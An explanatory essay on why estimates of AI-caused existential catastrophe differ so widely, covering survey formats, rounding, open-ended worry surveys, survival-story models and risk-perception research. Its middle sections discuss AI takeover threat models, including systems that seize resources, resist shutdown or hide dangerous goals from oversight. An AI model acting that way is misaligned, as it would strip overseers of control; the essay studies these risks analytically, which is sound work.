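The format and the examples changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described a further test to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the team removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to convey that the risk is very low. If the latter, their exact number means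 little, because a different list would have produced a different one.

The examples may well have lowered the answers, but the percentage format may also have raised them. titotal argues that people are used to percentages between 1 and 100 and switch to odds for anything rarer, so asking for a percentage could steer them towards answers above 1%. A form that asks for several probabilities adding up to 100% makes small numbers even more awkward. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance has to enter 0.0001% and divide 99.9999% among the other outcomes.

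Odds aren't a neutral format either. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and communicators should avoid comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. The follow-up survey's list of examples invited that kind of comparison.

People with the same attitude can give very different estimates, as an anecdote from Karger shows. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI-caused extinction. When asked whether she put the chance at zero, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was "maybe like 15%". Another optimist might say one in a million. In a survey, Khan would count as worried, since her figure is three times the AI researchers' median.

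When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, the team hadn't yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so it was unclear whether they are as easily swayed as the public. One member of the team, writing in a personal capacity, expected both groups to be less affected, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities.

These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how large the remaining effect would be. A format effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still be a factor of 600, enough to turn an expert's 3% into 0.005%. But many tournament participants gave extremely low numbers without the list of examples, so the original format didn't prevent them from answering below 1%.

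The format of a question also affects AI researchers' answers about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence, and asked others for the probability within a given number of years. Respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

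Their answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% on all three versions of the question. But every version asked for a percentage, so we can't tell from these results how researchers would have answered in odds.

Format could therefore explain part of the spread at the low end, where one expert expresses "very unlikely" as 1% and another as one in a million. It could not explain an estimate like Yampolskiy's, because an expert who thought catastrophe very unlikely would not answer 99%.

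Researchers can find out which format works best by asking about events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, and comparing the answers with the records. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of rare events. The team would still have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with unprecedented events.

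### Round numbers and "50%"

People also create peaks by rounding. In an experiment on probability judgments, *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) found that about 55% of answers were multiples of 5. If people had used every whole number from 0 to 100 equally often, the share would have been about 21%.

The AI Impacts results show this effect. On the general extinction question, the median answer was 5% and about 47% of researchers answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% answered between 5% and 10%. A histogram with narrow bars would show a deep valley there, but answers of 5% and 10% are too close to mark rival camps.

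Rounding matters most for small probabilities. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), a paper on testing people's economic expectations, notes that if someone rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% could stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The top of that range is three times the bottom, whereas an answer of 50% would stand for 47.5% to 52.5%, a much smaller relative difference. Someone who rounds this way would also answer 0% for any probability below 2.5%, whether it was 2% or one in a billion.

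Round numbers don't always stand for a more exact belief. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers interviewed members of the public and asked what they would consider a high risk of cancer. Answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, but more than half were 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Over half of the participants were unclear about why they had chosen their number. If AI researchers choose numbers in a similar way, some of the difference between estimates of 5% and 20% comes from habit.

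Some of these peaks may be higher because people repeat a conventional answer. titotal describes how a well-known thinker's estimate of 5% could become the respectable, moderate answer in a community, as others defer to it or remember it when asked. A cluster of identical answers would then represent far fewer independent judgments.

People who don't know how likely something is may also avoid small numbers because they seem overconfident. titotal imagines Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. Ed feels that 1% would be too confident, so he says 5%, about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000. The example shows that ignorance is no reason to think an event has at least a 5% chance. But it doesn't show that 5% is too high for AI, because AI has no equivalent of the geological record to compare it with.

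In conversation, "fifty-fifty" often means "I don't know", so someone with no idea may answer 50%. As an estimate, though, 50% is a specific claim that the event is as likely to happen as not. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained this to respondents before asking for their probabilities.

The two meanings of 50% can create a second peak on their own. Suppose 80 of 100 experts give estimates that average 9%, most of them near zero, and the other 20 answer 50% because they have no estimate. The chart will have a separate peak at 50%, and the average will rise to about 17%, although nobody in the group believes the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

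A survey that let people give a range could distinguish experts who are completely uncertain from those who have weighed the arguments and found them evenly balanced. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the European Food Safety Authority suggests that experts who can't settle on one range of probabilities choose several, up to the full range from 0% to 100%, which expresses complete uncertainty.

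### Asking researchers what worries them

People who are asked for the probability of extinction will give a number even if they seldom think about the subject. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the AI Impacts survey partly for this reason. They argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

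Their own survey, run from University College London in the summer of 2024, asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers from researchers around the world, only about a tenth of whom worked in the UK. They sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

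The London question measures priority, not probability, so its result can be reconciled with the AI Impacts survey, where 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Another might have left extinction out because it seemed too distant, or because they saw nothing they could do about it.

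AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities when they rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. It also drew the most ratings of "extreme concern", while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh on that measure. Researchers' worries therefore differ much less between the two surveys than one would expect from the 58% and 3.4% figures.

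Both surveys had low response rates. The London team invited 99,516 researchers, and 5,318 finished the questionnaire. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, speculated in Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey attracted more junior people, who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard. Even if it did, the effect on its results was probably small, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

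The open question also gives a rough upper limit on how many researchers are nearly certain of catastrophe, since someone who expects AI to destroy humanity is unlikely to name misinformation as their greatest worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists all the categories in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Some researchers may have described a fear of catastrophe in other words, so the limit should include worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 10.4% of the answers, and many of those researchers are probably far from certain of disaster. So neither the London survey nor the AI Impacts one found a large camp of near-certain pessimists. The open question is much less useful for telling low estimates apart, because a researcher who puts the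 risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 5% could both have answered "misinformation".

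## Would advanced AI lead to either disaster or utopia, with little in between?

Some people would expect either disaster or near-utopia however a survey worded its questions, because of an argument about the technology itself. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre sketches a simplified version of the argument, which Lovre considers standard on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. At some point, people build an incredibly powerful AI. If they have solved the alignment problem and apply the solution, the future is close to utopia. Otherwise, everyone dies. On this argument, a chart of how likely each future is, from worthless to as good as possible, has a peak at each end.

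The argument that advanced AI would lead to either disaster or utopia, with little in between, is about the spread of outcomes within a single forecast. Two people who accept it can still give very different estimates of catastrophe, because it doesn't establish how likely each outcome is. Lovre rejects the argument and expects a future more like the present.

### Why the outcomes could be extreme

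A weak AI system does limited good or harm, whatever its goals. A system that could outplan every government and company would achieve much more of whatever it aimed at, so a small difference in its goals could make a huge difference to the result.

The system could be dangerous without being hostile. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems run on physical resources that people also need, and that more power helps with almost any goal. Even a system whose only goal was to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, more electricity and protection from anyone who might switch it off.

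Losing control may also be irreversible. Flying became safe because investigators looked for the fault after a crash and engineers redesigned the part. A system powerful enough to take control from people could also stop them from taking it back, so they might never learn from the mistake.

Success could be just as far-reaching. AI that was much more capable than people and did what they wanted could speed up work on disease, poverty and clean energy. It could also make a good outcome more likely to last by helping to prevent other catastrophes, including ones caused by later AI systems.

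If disaster and utopia are both permanent and everything in between is temporary, the case for expecting one of the two extremes depends heavily on the time frame. Suppose a middling world has a 1% chance each year of turning into one of them. It would have a 74% chance of still being in the middle after 30 years, but only a 5% chance after 300. Two experts could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to expect extremes, because one is thinking about the next few decades and the other about the next few centuries. Time frames can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because in the AI Impacts survey, which covered the long run, the typical researcher still gave most of the probability to milder outcomes.

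### Futures in the middle

Lovre gives several reasons to expect those milder outcomes. AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and on average made it more resilient, before anyone builds one that could permanently disempower humanity. AI's abilities may also stay uneven, so that it surpasses every human mathematician but not people in general. Trading with AI systems may be easier than many expect. Even if alignment is fairly easy, Lovre doubts humanity will use it for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The future would then be a compromise between many parties, as the present is.

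Lovre calls this a "quick and dirty list" and doesn't defend it in detail. Gradual progress is probably the most important item, because it would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, though they would have to use it well. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes get ahead of safety methods, even if AI also helps with safety research, so gradual progress could still include many dangerous periods. Uneven abilities are only partly reassuring, since a system that was bad at most things could still do enormous harm if it was extremely good at hacking or persuasion.

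Cappelen and colleagues also describe intermediate futures, in which AI systems take over the world's governments but otherwise let people flourish, or humanity lives on in something like a wildlife refuge. They count losing only political control as survival, because they consider humanity "destroyed" only if it goes extinct, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. Under a definition of existential catastrophe that includes permanent disempowerment, the same futures could count as disasters. Some of the apparent gap between disaster and utopia may therefore come from definitions that have no category for the futures in between.

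The good futures vary too. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of the best future within its reach. A few people could own most of the resources in space if the law lets whoever gets there first claim them. Society might treat digital minds as property, even if they can suffer.

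MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of the value of a future as the product of many factors. A future that scored 80% on each of five factors would have 33% of the possible value, and a score near zero on any one factor would bring the total close to zero. A critic of the series replied that a product of positive factors leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as ones in which suffering spreads across the universe.

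MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects that if it survives, the future will have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

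These numbers depend on a very demanding standard, the best feasible future, which goes better than 99.99% of the possibilities and might fill galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast it with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, in a world without war. If total value grows with population size, this utopia could be worth so little compared with a flourishing galaxy that it would appear almost at the same point as extinction on a chart. On a scale of how good people's lives are, it would be near the top. So the same forecast, of either extinction or common-sense utopia, could have one peak or two depending on the scale.

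Few people judge the future by the more demanding scale. On that scale, a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this isn't intuitively obvious. Survey respondents who expect an "extremely good" outcome are probably imagining something much closer to common-sense utopia. The essays therefore give little reason to doubt that AI could lead to what most people would call utopia.

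### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues focus on disaster and ask how humanity could avoid it for the next few thousand years. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could turn out false in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories".

Scientific barriers may prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. Developers might run out of human-written data, for example, or find that larger language models never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues think such problems matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years. They add that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because millions of roughly human-level systems could end up running much of the economy and many weapons.

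Humanity could also ban the research. A ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, even though any country or company could gain a great deal by breaking it. An accident might persuade people to accept a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But people tolerate a lot of harm from useful technology. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and governments have not banned all polluting devices.

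If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, even if it doesn't care about people. But an indifferent AI could still come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to control it. Even a harmless AI wouldn't end the danger. If it flew off into space and left everyone alone, AI developers would go back to work on a more useful one, because companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors.

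In the last story, oversight, people reliably detect and shut down AI systems that aim to destroy humanity. But small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one such failure over a thousand years would be 63%.

Starting with how humanity might survive shifts the burden of proof. Critics often dismiss stories about AI takeover as speculative, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that people who are confident of survival also rely on speculative stories. This is a fair point against anyone who treats safety as the default. But it doesn't show that the survival stories are unlikely, and requiring them to keep humanity safe for thousands of years makes all four look weaker than they would over a century.

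### How disagreements about control multiply

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is a product:

P(destruction) = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄

F₁ is the probability that scientific barriers fail to stop extremely powerful AI. F₂, F₃ and F₄ are the probabilities that a ban, benign goals and oversight fail, each given that everything before it has failed.

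| Barriers fail | Ban fails | Benign goals fail | Oversight fails | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

The top three rows are examples from Cappelen and colleagues. The pessimist gives each safeguard a failure probability nine times the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's total is 6,561 times as high.

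The other rows show the effect of beliefs about controlling extremely powerful AI alone, once it exists. Someone very confident in benign goals and oversight gets 0.25%, and someone with very little confidence gets 20%, although they agree on whether such AI will be built. A milder disagreement, between 0.3 and 0.7, still produces estimates of 2% and 12%.

Control has no special role in the formula, however. Changing the first two probabilities instead of the last two would have the same effect. Beliefs about control can be the main source of disagreement only if experts differ more about control than about whether anyone will build extremely powerful AI. Whether they do also depends on whose control counts, since a ban is a form of control by humanity as a whole. If the first probability stays at 0.5 and the other three move together from 0.1 to 0.9, the total rises from 0.05% to 36%.

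Multiplication doesn't automatically produce two camps, either. Suppose that, for each of the four safeguards, half the experts are very confident (a 0.1 chance of failure) and half are very doubtful (0.9), and that their views on the four are unrelated. Only one expert in sixteen would estimate the risk of catastrophe at 66%. A quarter would put it at about 7%, and the rest below 1%. Two camps at opposite ends would appear only if the same people tended to be confident, or doubtful, about all four safeguards. A general attitude to technology could cause this, as could a belief about one underlying fact, such as how well AI systems can deceive people.

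The last two probabilities are particularly easy to get wrong because of what they assume. F₄, for example, is about extremely powerful systems whose goals have already turned out to be dangerous, and which may be good at hiding those goals. An expert who instead pictures today's systems, for which they might reasonably think oversight works well, will probably put the risk too low.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who sees an 80% chance that either barriers or a ban will succeed still needs at least 75% confidence in benign goals or oversight to bring the risk down to 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but some engineers would readily accept 75%, and with 95% confidence the risk would be only 1%. The calculation shows which beliefs an optimist needs, but whether those beliefs are reasonable depends on the evidence about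 control.

### Does uncertainty make a low risk more likely?

So far, each person has had a single number for each step. Alex Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that uncertainty about the steps should lead people to expect a lower risk. The essay won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

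Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was, adapting the steps from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Fourteen of the respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each step, respondents assumed that the earlier steps had happened and that people invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

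| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97% | 95% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 73% | 76% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 63% | 69% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85% | 86% |
| AGI goes on to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 57% | 76% |
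| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% | 91% |
| All six steps happen | 19% | 30% |

The experts differed most from the whole group on the fifth step, which is whether people can stop a misaligned AGI that already has the means to do damage. If the experts had given this step 57%, as the whole group did, their total would have been 22% instead of 30%. This step therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the experts' total and the group's 19%. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 14 self-described experts, all from communities that already worry about AI.

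To account for uncertainty, Bates applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how many alien civilizations exist. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Each result represents a possible world with its own level of risk.

The results lean towards low risk because one low answer reduces the product more than one high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls below 1%, and raising another to 100% only brings it to 1.3%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% comes from averaging the results in log-odds.

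For anyone who has to act on a single probability, 1.6% is too low. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall risk is then 25%, but averaging in log-odds gives 9%. An ordinary average of Bates's simulated worlds gives about 10%. Bates replies that any single figure hides what matters most, because low-risk and high-risk worlds require different plans. Similarly, a family whose house has either sound or deadly wiring should find out which it is before deciding what to do, whatever the average risk of fire.

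Mixing the answers of different people is a more serious problem. Suppose one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks the answer for each step from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6%, and 89% of the simulated worlds have a risk below 1%. Almost all of these worlds combine the answers of an optimist and a pessimist in a way that neither would accept. The effect on the real survey was smaller, but keeping each respondent's answers together still raises the average from about 10% to 17%.

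The choice of steps also matters, because uncertainty about each step creates many low-risk worlds when catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, but many high-risk worlds when safety requires several things to go right. With four steps at 50% each, the risk is 6% if all four have to go wrong for a catastrophe, but 94% if all four have to go right to avoid one. Critics of the essay made this objection, and Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model itself needed a separate analysis. The survival stories have the same weakness, since they also assume that one working safeguard is enough.

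Bates's results show why someone with moderate doubts about every step could reasonably think the risk is probably small but possibly enormous. They don't show that the true risk is low. They are also no evidence that advanced AI would lead to either disaster or utopia, because the six steps don't distinguish between the futures without a catastrophe.

### What the arguments take for granted

In *AI going rogue?*, the sociologically minded critics Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to much of this kind of reasoning. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024, narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and looked for assumptions the papers left unstated or undefended.

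Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers linked a loss of control to AI becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining the connection. Definitions of AGI were vague. Many papers calculated probabilities or dates, which Bareis and colleagues think makes speculation seem precise and the people behind it seem like experts on the future. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. One of the few exceptions was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful.

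The criticism of false precision applies to the survival stories too, since nobody has measured any of the four probabilities. Their main use is to show where people disagree and how much each disagreement matters. The criticism about consciousness applies less well, because an AI could compete with people for resources or resist shutdown without being conscious if it had goals and enough ability to pursue them.

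Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence doesn't establish this. A conclusion may be true even if many authors argue for it badly, and there may be better arguments outside the review. The review covered only two databases and left out books, blogs and other work where much of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't cover every scientific view, and suspect that critics of the idea also tend to publish elsewhere.

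Their point about material conditions is the most useful for estimating the risk, and it doesn't always support the optimists. A shortage of advanced chips could delay extremely powerful AI and make a ban easier to enforce, but competition between companies and countries could make a ban harder to agree on and tempt developers to cut back on oversight.

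## How do control and dread shape judgments of risk in general?

If dread and a sense of control make estimates of AI risk diverge, they should also affect how people judge more familiar dangers. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, prompted largely by public arguments over nuclear power. Earlier, in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr had compared the risks and benefits of many activities. For a given level of benefit, people ran higher risks in activities he called voluntary, such as sailing their own boat, than in involuntary ones. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, points out that these labels don't fit well, since someone who takes a car ferry has also chosen to travel. Unlike the sailor, though, the ferry passenger can't steer.

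### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) looked for the qualities that matter by asking people directly. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each hazard, scoring the least risky one 10 and the others in proportion, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got 20.

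Participants also rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, including how voluntary and how new the risk is, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, whether it kills many people at once, and how much people dread it. For control, they rated how far "personal skill or diligence" can prevent death or serious injury, not whether engineers or governments can control the hazard.

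This method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, then averages everyone's ratings, which leaves nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the nine rise and fall together. Factor analysis replaces them with a smaller set of underlying dimensions, much as a teacher might replace closely related marks in algebra and geometry with a single score for mathematics. With two dimensions, each rating (measured from its average) is approximately

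rating ≈ a × (hazard's score on dimension 1) + b × (hazard's score on dimension 2)

The numbers a and b, called loadings, depend on the quality and are the same for every hazard. They range from −1 to 1, like correlations. A loading near zero means that the quality is almost unrelated to that dimension.

Two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation among the averaged 1978 ratings. Researchers now usually call them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is the group of qualities introduced earlier. Hazards high on unknown risk are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power was an extreme case of both kinds of risk.

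Of the nine qualities, only dread and the likelihood of death correlated significantly with perceived risk in 1978, with a correlation of 0.64 for dread. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science, Paul Slovic added that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risks reduced and strictly regulated.

### Low control without high perceived risk

People still rank these hazards in much the same order. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, put the same questions to 75 American adults in 2013. Their ranking of perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the earlier one, but the link between perceived risk and the desire for more safety had mostly disappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, but on average considered that risk close to acceptable.

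The 2013 ratings show that control and perceived risk can follow different patterns. A 7 means highly controllable in the second column and highly dreaded in the third.

| Hazard | Control (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Perceived risk (lowest = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 2.2 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Surgery | 2.7 | 4.6 | 45 |
| X-rays | 3.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Handguns | 4.9 | 4.4 | 77 |
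| Smoking | 5.0 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Bicycles | 5.4 | 1.6 | 20 |

In a 1978 study, the correlation between perceived control and perceived risk was only −0.04. People felt they had much less control over flying than over smoking or handguns, but they rated flying as less risky than either. This is probably because participants were judging how deadly each hazard is, and people feel they have some control over some of the deadliest hazards, such as smoking.

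Unexpectedly, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that each extra point of control went with about 15 more points of perceived risk when the other eight qualities were held statistically constant. This result is hard to interpret because it depends on comparing hazards that differ in control but are equally dreaded, voluntary, fatal and so on, and a list of 30 contains few such hazards. Still, neither study supports a simple rule that a hazard seems riskier when people feel less able to control it.

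### Is control part of dread?

Whether control is part of the dread dimension seems to depend on the study. Fox-Glassman and Weber report these loadings on that dimension for both years.

| Quality | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Dreaded | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophic | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.24 | −0.88 |

A squared loading is the share of a quality's variation that the dimension accounts for. For control, that share rose from 6% to 77% over those 35 years, which makes it look as if control had become part of dread.

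Most of this change probably comes from the analysis, not from people's attitudes. Factor analysis has to place its two dimensions somewhere, as a mapmaker has to decide which way is up, and the same ratings can give different loadings if the dimensions point in different directions. A better check is the correlation that the two dimensions together imply between control and dread. To find it, multiply the two qualities' loadings on each dimension and add the results:

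1978: (−0.83 × 0.67) + (−0.24 × 0.60) ≈ −0.70

2013: (−0.34 × −0.20) + (−0.88 × 0.90) ≈ −0.72

So people dreaded uncontrollable hazards about as consistently in 1978 as in 2013, but the link between dread and lack of knowledge changed. By the same calculation, the correlation between dread and how little people know about a risk they are exposed to was 0.36 in 1978 and −0.17 in 2013.

Control and dread were strongly correlated (−0.7), but while dread was related to perceived risk, control had almost no relationship with it in 1978. A researcher who measures only dread therefore can't assume that perceived control would give the same results.

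Newer work separates control from dread more clearly. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the Journal of Risk Research, used surveys of the US public about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, a dread dimension combined ratings of how catastrophic, dreaded and fatal each one was. In two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension.

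The name "dread" may be misleading. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave people in 28 countries questionnaires about the usual dread qualities, some worded neutrally and others emotionally. The emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, and didn't change estimates of how severe the consequences would be. Griffiths concluded that the dread dimension is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion is tied to control and choice instead. If that is right, someone could score high on dread just by believing that a hazard would kill many people.

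### Averages hide individuals

The most serious criticism of the psychometric paradigm is that it relies on averaged ratings. Sjöberg points out that its dimensions seem to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk when researchers average the ratings, but only about 20% of the variation in individual judgments.

A simple model shows how the same data could produce both figures. Let S be the variance that the dimensions explain, N the variance that comes from personal differences, and n the number of people in each average. If the personal differences are independent of one another, then

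share explained = S / (S + N/n)

Suppose S is 20 and N is 80. For one person, the dimensions explain 20% of the variation. For averages of 50 people, N/n falls to 1.6 and the dimensions explain 93% of the variation, although each person's judgments are no easier to predict.

Averages also can't show whether the people who think nuclear power is hardest to control are the ones who find it riskiest. They only show whether people in general find it riskier or less controllable than another hazard, such as cycling. The differences between people matter for AI, because many people are disagreeing about a single hazard.

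Most studies that stopped averaging ratings also started comparing people instead of hazards, so it was unclear which change had weakened the results. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the effects of the two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile. Each change reduced the dimensions' explanatory power by a similar amount. However, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that two dimensions, catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, explained individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought.

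The dimensions may also leave out something important. Sjöberg found that perceived risk depends on whether people think a technology tampers with nature, and that in some data this belief accounts for much of the apparent effect of dread. In a 2006 review, Sjöberg also concluded that novelty has little effect on perceived risk.

Sjöberg also objects that dread is probably a result of perceived risk, not a cause. Someone who becomes convinced that a nearby reactor is unsafe will start to dread it. Dread and perceived risk would be correlated either way, and most studies in this tradition measured both only once, so they can't show which causes the other.

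### Does choosing a lottery ticket create an illusion of control?

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and the best-known ones on control involve games of chance. The psychologist Ellen Langer published a series of these on the illusion of control in 1975. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe her most famous experiment, in which 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets that showed football players. Twenty-seven workers chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to the other 26.

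Before the draw, the experimenter asked the workers how much they would want for their ticket. Those who had chosen their own asked for over $8 on average, and the others asked for about $2. Since the prize was $53 and there were 53 tickets, each ticket was worth $1 on average. The result seemed to show that just choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win.

However, people can ask more for a ticket without thinking it is more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) suggests that workers who chose their ticket may have liked its player more, and may also have expected to feel worse if they sold it and it then won.

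Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust, but they couldn't confirm it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win. On a 9-point scale, people who chose averaged 5.49 and people who didn't averaged 5.45. In another, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Hiding the odds made no difference either.

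Choice sometimes seemed to make people more confident, but Klusowski and colleagues traced this to beliefs participants already held. Suppose 30 people out of 100 think the middle of three identical tickets is luckier. If everyone can choose, all 30 will take the middle ticket and feel confident. If the experimenter assigns tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 will get it. The group that chose will seem more confident, although choosing changed nobody's mind.

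The same process could matter outside lotteries. If engineers who work on a technology are more confident that people can control it, the work may have made them confident, or confident people may have been more likely to take the job.

These experiments make it risky to assume that any feeling of involvement will lower people's estimates of danger, but they don't rule out every illusion of control. Langer also used other cues, such as an opponent who seemed nervous in a card game of pure chance. An illusion of control is unusually easy to identify in a lottery, because the player has no influence over the outcome. It is harder to identify in AI developers, because nobody knows how much influence they will have over a future system.

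### Other people's risks, and other people's control

There is better evidence that perceived control goes with optimism about oneself. In a 2002 meta-analysis, *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen found that the more controllable people think an event is, the more optimistic they tend to be about their own chances compared with other people's.

Sjöberg reports a similar pattern across hazards. People rate most risks as smaller for themselves than for others, and the gap is usually larger when they think individuals have more control. It is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. A nonsmoker is right to rate their own risk from smoking as smaller, so the bias appears only in the group as a whole, whose members can't all have a below-average risk.

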